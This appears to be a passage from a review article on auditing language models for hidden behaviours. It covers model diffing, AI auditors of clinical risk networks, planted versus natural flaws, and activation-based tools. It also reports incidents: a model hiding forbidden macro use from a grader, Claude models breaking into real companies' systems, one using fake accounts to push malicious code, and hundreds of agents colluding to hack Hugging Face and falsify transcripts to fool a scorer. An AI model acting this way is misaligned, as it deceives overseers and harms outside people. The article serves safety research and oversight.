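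An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can also look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two such methods on AuditBench. The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and splits the difference into simple parts:

W_tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern in the layer's input (v) and writes one pattern to its output (u), and σ is the part's size. The method keeps only the largest part, on the theory that a planted behaviour is concentrated there while incidental changes are spread across the others.

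The black-box method exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores for the next token. Suppose "Moscow" scores −1 in the original model and 1 in the tuned one, which is still too low for the word to appear. Adding three times the difference to the tuned model's score raises it to 7, making the hidden preference visible. When no original model is available, a model instructed to behave safely can take its place.

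The white-box method did much better than earlier methods on models trained with documents, but had almost no advantage on models trained with conversations. The black-box method matched it. Both methods look for what fine-tuning changed, so they could miss a flaw the original model already had.

### Clinical networks

Hospitals use small networks that estimate risk from a patient's details. These networks allow a cleaner test of whether an auditor needs to see inside a network, because researchers can check every claim about them by calculation.

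Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some of the data, they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds 6. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to explain what each network computed.

With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra reliably described networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found a planted interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. With a calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, even when the network had 38,401 weights, and it gave no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did equally well whether the calculator gave it the weights or only the network's predictions.

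Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra found the affected group in all six runs, including three without the weights. When Astra tried to repair the network by editing its weights, it corrected most of the bias but disturbed the predictions for other patients. A simple script did slightly better.

Astra reported the networks' noise as accurately as their planted structure. On networks with nothing planted, it listed between three and eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were real features of the networks, and Astra measured their size correctly, but they came from accidents of training and did not reflect anything about patients. Training more networks did not always expose such accidents, since three networks trained on different samples of the same patients shared several interactions that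 the simulation did not contain.

An explanation can therefore be faithful to a network and still mislead a doctor. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from 19,435 stroke patients to measure how often this happens. They trained eight models on patients who joined the trial early, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and had Astra audit all 32 using only their predictions. In the eight clean models, Astra found 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

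Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra averaged 17 reports per run on clean models and 10 on flawed ones. A script written to detect the flaws found all 24, although the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem, so the result doesn't show how well it would find a kind that the instructions didn't name.

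A third study, Nusrat and Nusrat's *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy plans need a physicist's attention. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without any tools and named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It repaired all 16, typically by changing three numbers out of 433. However, it also had trouble with healthy networks, clearing only two of five without being forced to give a verdict. Some repairs used such large weights that they failed in the lower-precision arithmetic that hospitals might use for speed. Most of these networks then sent every plan through without review.

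Black-box testing found the ordinary flaws faster than reading the weights did. Each method found the hidden trigger in only one of three networks. The trigger was a narrow range of tumour volumes in which the network ignored a missing structure.

Triggers are the main reason to be cautious about extending these results to language models. A clinical network has about 20 inputs, and its output usually changes smoothly with them, so a few hundred well-chosen queries reveal most of what it does. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. An auditor can't sample those densely and may have to look inside the model to learn which ones to try.

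### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Developers already use planted flaws as evidence about their products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of its four supporting claims draws on the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. By itself, that experience supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

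Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them with a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. The good results from comparing models before and after fine-tuning may depend on this change, which a flaw that developed gradually throughout training might not produce. The 2025 teams similarly relied on documents that spelled out the flaw.

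In other ways, natural flaws can be easier to investigate. No one had trained early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to conceal why they replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions led researchers to faulty training examples. The investigators also had strange transcripts to start from, whereas auditors in most of the contests had no such leads. Models trained not to confess are a harder test than many real flaws would pose, though perhaps a fair test of auditing a model that was deceiving its developers.

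In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of four kinds of model to 22.2% on the hardest, although all four kinds had the same 14 planted behaviours. Nobody knows which kind a naturally flawed model would resemble, so the success rate on any one kind is a poor predictor of success in a real audit. The ranking of tools is also uncertain, because white-box tools raised the success rate on one kind and lowered it on another.

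The contests also provide little evidence about false alarms, because every model in them has a flaw. Suppose that one real model in 50 has a hidden objective, and that an auditor raises an alarm on 95% of such models and on 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 models, the auditor would flag 19 of the 20 with hidden objectives and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. The clinical studies, which did include healthy networks, suggest that false alarms are a serious weakness of current AI auditors.

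### Internal evidence from real models

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used NLAs to study a case in which the model had cheated during training. Its instructions forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's output referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader, while the model's written reasoning mentioned neither. The false statement was already suspicious, but only the NLA's output gave a motive for it.

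On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, NLA descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware it was being tested. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for conversations with real users.

Finding an incident still depends on transcripts. In 2026, Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents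 and no others as serious. NLAs are far too slow for such a search, but they can help explain an incident once someone has found it.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had realised they were being tested. Internal evidence could help to settle that question.

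Auditors can't easily tell these explanations apart by reading transcripts, because a model may not write down its suspicion. Steering the newer models away from that suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could help.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

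Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. This was far more than outsiders usually see but too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) notes that the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers.

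The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either, because the agents expected the scorer to read them and looked for ways to alter them. They learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Activations would have been a useful second source, but neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions them (Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The other 95% of the attackers ran on an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. Henry quotes METR as saying that it could not query this model and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

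Henry argues that a monitor reading activations would not have depended on what the agents chose to write. He concedes that such monitors have failed against attackers who had access to the monitor or control over the model's training. The tools might also have struggled here, because the transcripts were extremely long and hundreds of agents were involved. But investigators would not have needed activations recorded during the attack, since anyone with a model's weights and a transcript can recompute them. Keeping the weights of a model involved in an incident therefore allows investigators to examine its internals later.

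### What outside auditors can see and publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside auditor's conclusions depend on access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and could not run their own tests. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

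This endorsement is narrow. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it may rise as they become more capable, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the increase.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI is speeding up AI research. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

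Readers can check less of this second assessment. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could freely state its overall conclusions and say whether the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

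The law may eventually give auditors access that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This wording doesn't mention activations, but it is broad enough to cover them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. If auditors under either law receive only documents, as METR did in October, they can't use a probe, an SAE or an NLA.
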